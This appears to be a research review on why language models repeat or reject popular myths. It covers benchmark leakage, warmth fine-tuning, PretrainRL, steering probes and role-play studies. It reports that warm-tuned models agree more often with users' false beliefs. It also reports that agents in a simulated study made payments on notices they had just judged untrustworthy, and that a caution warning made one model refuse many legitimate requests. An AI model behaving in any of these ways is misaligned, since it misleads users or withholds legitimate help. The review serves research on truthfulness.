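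**Leaked test questions** could raise models' scores without making them more truthful on other questions. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training text. Other tests are widely affected too. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, were contaminated in one large collection of web text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination has recently worsened sharply and now affects base models too. Leaks could therefore explain part of the improvement in base models, but how much is unknown.

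### Were these models trained without source labels?

High scores are evidence that models don't need labels only if the models were trained without them. Some developers, such as those of Step 3.5 Flash, have disclosed that they use labels. Others may have used labels without mentioning them.

Even after developers remove an article's web address, the text may name the author or site, or cite a journal, so a model can learn to recognize medical journals without a label.

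The models in Gao and colleagues' comparison are clearer cases, because the researchers removed the addresses from one group's training text. But these models had no post-training, and their TruthfulQA scores were low. Researchers could test whether labels are necessary by giving a model trained without addresses the same post-training as a chatbot, then asking it about myths using questions that had not leaked into its training data. A high score would show that explicit labels are unnecessary, even if commercial developers use them.

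### Making models warmer makes them less truthful

Post-training can change how often a model repeats popular errors without teaching it anything about those errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the new replies.

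| Test | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 points |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The models' scores on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge hardly changed, except that Llama 8B got worse at the knowledge test, so the models had not simply become less capable. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Across the tests, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The warm tone, rather than fine-tuning in general, therefore seems to have caused most of the harm. Prompting models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

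Warm models may make more errors because a warm style makes them answer more like a friend or relative, and friends and relatives repeat more myths than doctors do. Or warmth may make models less likely to disagree with users. The second explanation fits the finding that the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief. But warm models also made more errors when users expressed no belief, so avoiding disagreement can't explain all the extra errors.

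### Lowering the probability of a false answer

PretrainRL works on individual facts. Liu and colleagues argue that frequent facts can crowd out rare ones. If a training text says a thousand times that one brand's shoes are red and only once that another's are blue, a model may learn to say "red" for any brand. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a fact from a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts in a standard form, and ask the model to complete it.
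2. Collect the wrong answers that the model considers most likely.
3. Train the model to prefer the correct answer to these wrong ones.
4. At the same time, train it to predict the correct answer in the ordinary way.

The loss for one pair of answers is

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(true) / p₀(true)) − log(p(false) / p₀(false))]) + λ × L_text

Here p is the model's current probability for an answer, p₀ is its probability before this training, and L_text is the ordinary prediction loss. β and λ set the strength of each part, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first part falls when the true answer becomes more likely relative to the false one, which can happen even if the true answer's own probability doesn't rise. For example, if the false answer falls from 50% to 5% and the true one stays at 1%, the first part falls, but the model still rarely gives the true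 answer. The second part corrects this by raising the true answer's probability directly.

The table shows accuracy on PopQA.

| Base model | Before | Ordinary further training | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Without the second part of the loss, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 9.7%. Both parts therefore seem necessary.

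Liu and colleagues' method is suited to correcting popular myths, though they did not test it on any. For a question about cracking knuckles, it would identify "arthritis" as the likely wrong answer, make it less probable and make the correction more probable. The model would not need to know who makes either claim. But the developer would still need a trustworthy list of answers, and if the knowledge graph contained the myth, the method would reinforce it.

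### Caution is not the same as discernment

Training a model to resist misinformation can also make it reject true information. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, such as fake payment requests, each paired with a legitimate one. The models could respond with simulated tools, for example by making the payment. Depending on the model, they acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy.

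A warning that notices might be misleading significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, it cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 89% to 48%.

Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices, which the models learned to refuse, and 249 genuine ones. The models then took fewer harmful actions in response to real scams and false claims outside the training set, so they had learned something more general than which notices to reject. The benefit was weaker when the models did not have to rate a notice's credibility before acting. These experiments concern new messages rather than remembered myths, but they show why a test of truthfulness should include true claims that sound doubtful.

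### Has the model learned the truth or a way of answering?

Post-training could make a model reject the arthritis myth in at least three ways. It could teach the model that this claim is false. It could lead the model to answer as a careful writer would, using what it had already learned about such writers. Or it could teach the model to say "no" more often. The second would be implicit source tracking, because the model would rely on what it knows about a kind of source, even if it can't name one or recall a particular document.

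PretrainRL is an example of the first, while Anthropic's 2021 results suggest something closer to the second. Anthropic trained its models to behave as if they always had a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. The largest models improved on TruthfulQA with this training, but without it larger models did worse than smaller ones, as GPT-3 had. A general prompt is unlikely to have taught the models the truth about hundreds of myths, so they had probably already learned many of the corrections.

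Warmth training provides similar evidence, because changing the models' style changed their answers while leaving most of their abilities intact. But neither result shows that the models were imitating a kind of writer. They might have an internal estimate of what is true that doesn't depend on writers, and training might change how much they use it.

In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) found signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B that distinguish true from false TruthfulQA answers. Their method, known as steering, subtracts the model's average internal activity on false answers from its average on true ones, then adds a multiple of this difference to the model's activity as it writes. Steering can change what a model says without retraining. This again suggests that post-training may often select among things the model has already learned.

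But the signal might partly reflect negation. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on language models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on 131 new answer pairs about misconceptions. These pairs reversed the usual cues, so that false answers contained negations and hedges while true ones were short, positive statements. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B was right 26.7% of the time, far below chance. When trained on the cleaned TruthfulQA set, it reached 45.0%, and most of the other classifiers also improved.

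This also weakens the evidence from Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, because either a careful persona or a habit of saying "no" could explain why Alpaca's improvement spread to unrelated myths. Repeating the experiment with the cleaned set and testing the model on surprising but true claims would help distinguish these two explanations.

To distinguish a careful persona from a general sense of truth, researchers need a test in which the writer is the only clue to the right answer. They could invent people and train a model on two conflicting sets of biographies, one in the style of accurate articles on other subjects and the other in the style of inaccurate ones. They would then post-train the model on true answers to ordinary questions, written in neither style, and ask it about the invented people. A model that had learned only specific corrections, or only to say "no", should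 favor neither set. If post-training made the model's answers match the biographies in the accurate style, that would be good evidence of implicit source tracking.

Role-playing offers another way to study the difference. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses statements chosen for a model playing Charles Darwin. Some are claims Darwin would have recognized as false in 1882, while others are claims people believed then but now know to be false. Researchers could similarly ask a chatbot to play a worried relative and examine its internal activity when it repeats the arthritis myth. If that activity still represented the claim as false, the model's assessment of the claim would not depend on its role. If the activity represented the claim as true, the model's usual answer would depend more on the kind of speaker it had learned to be.
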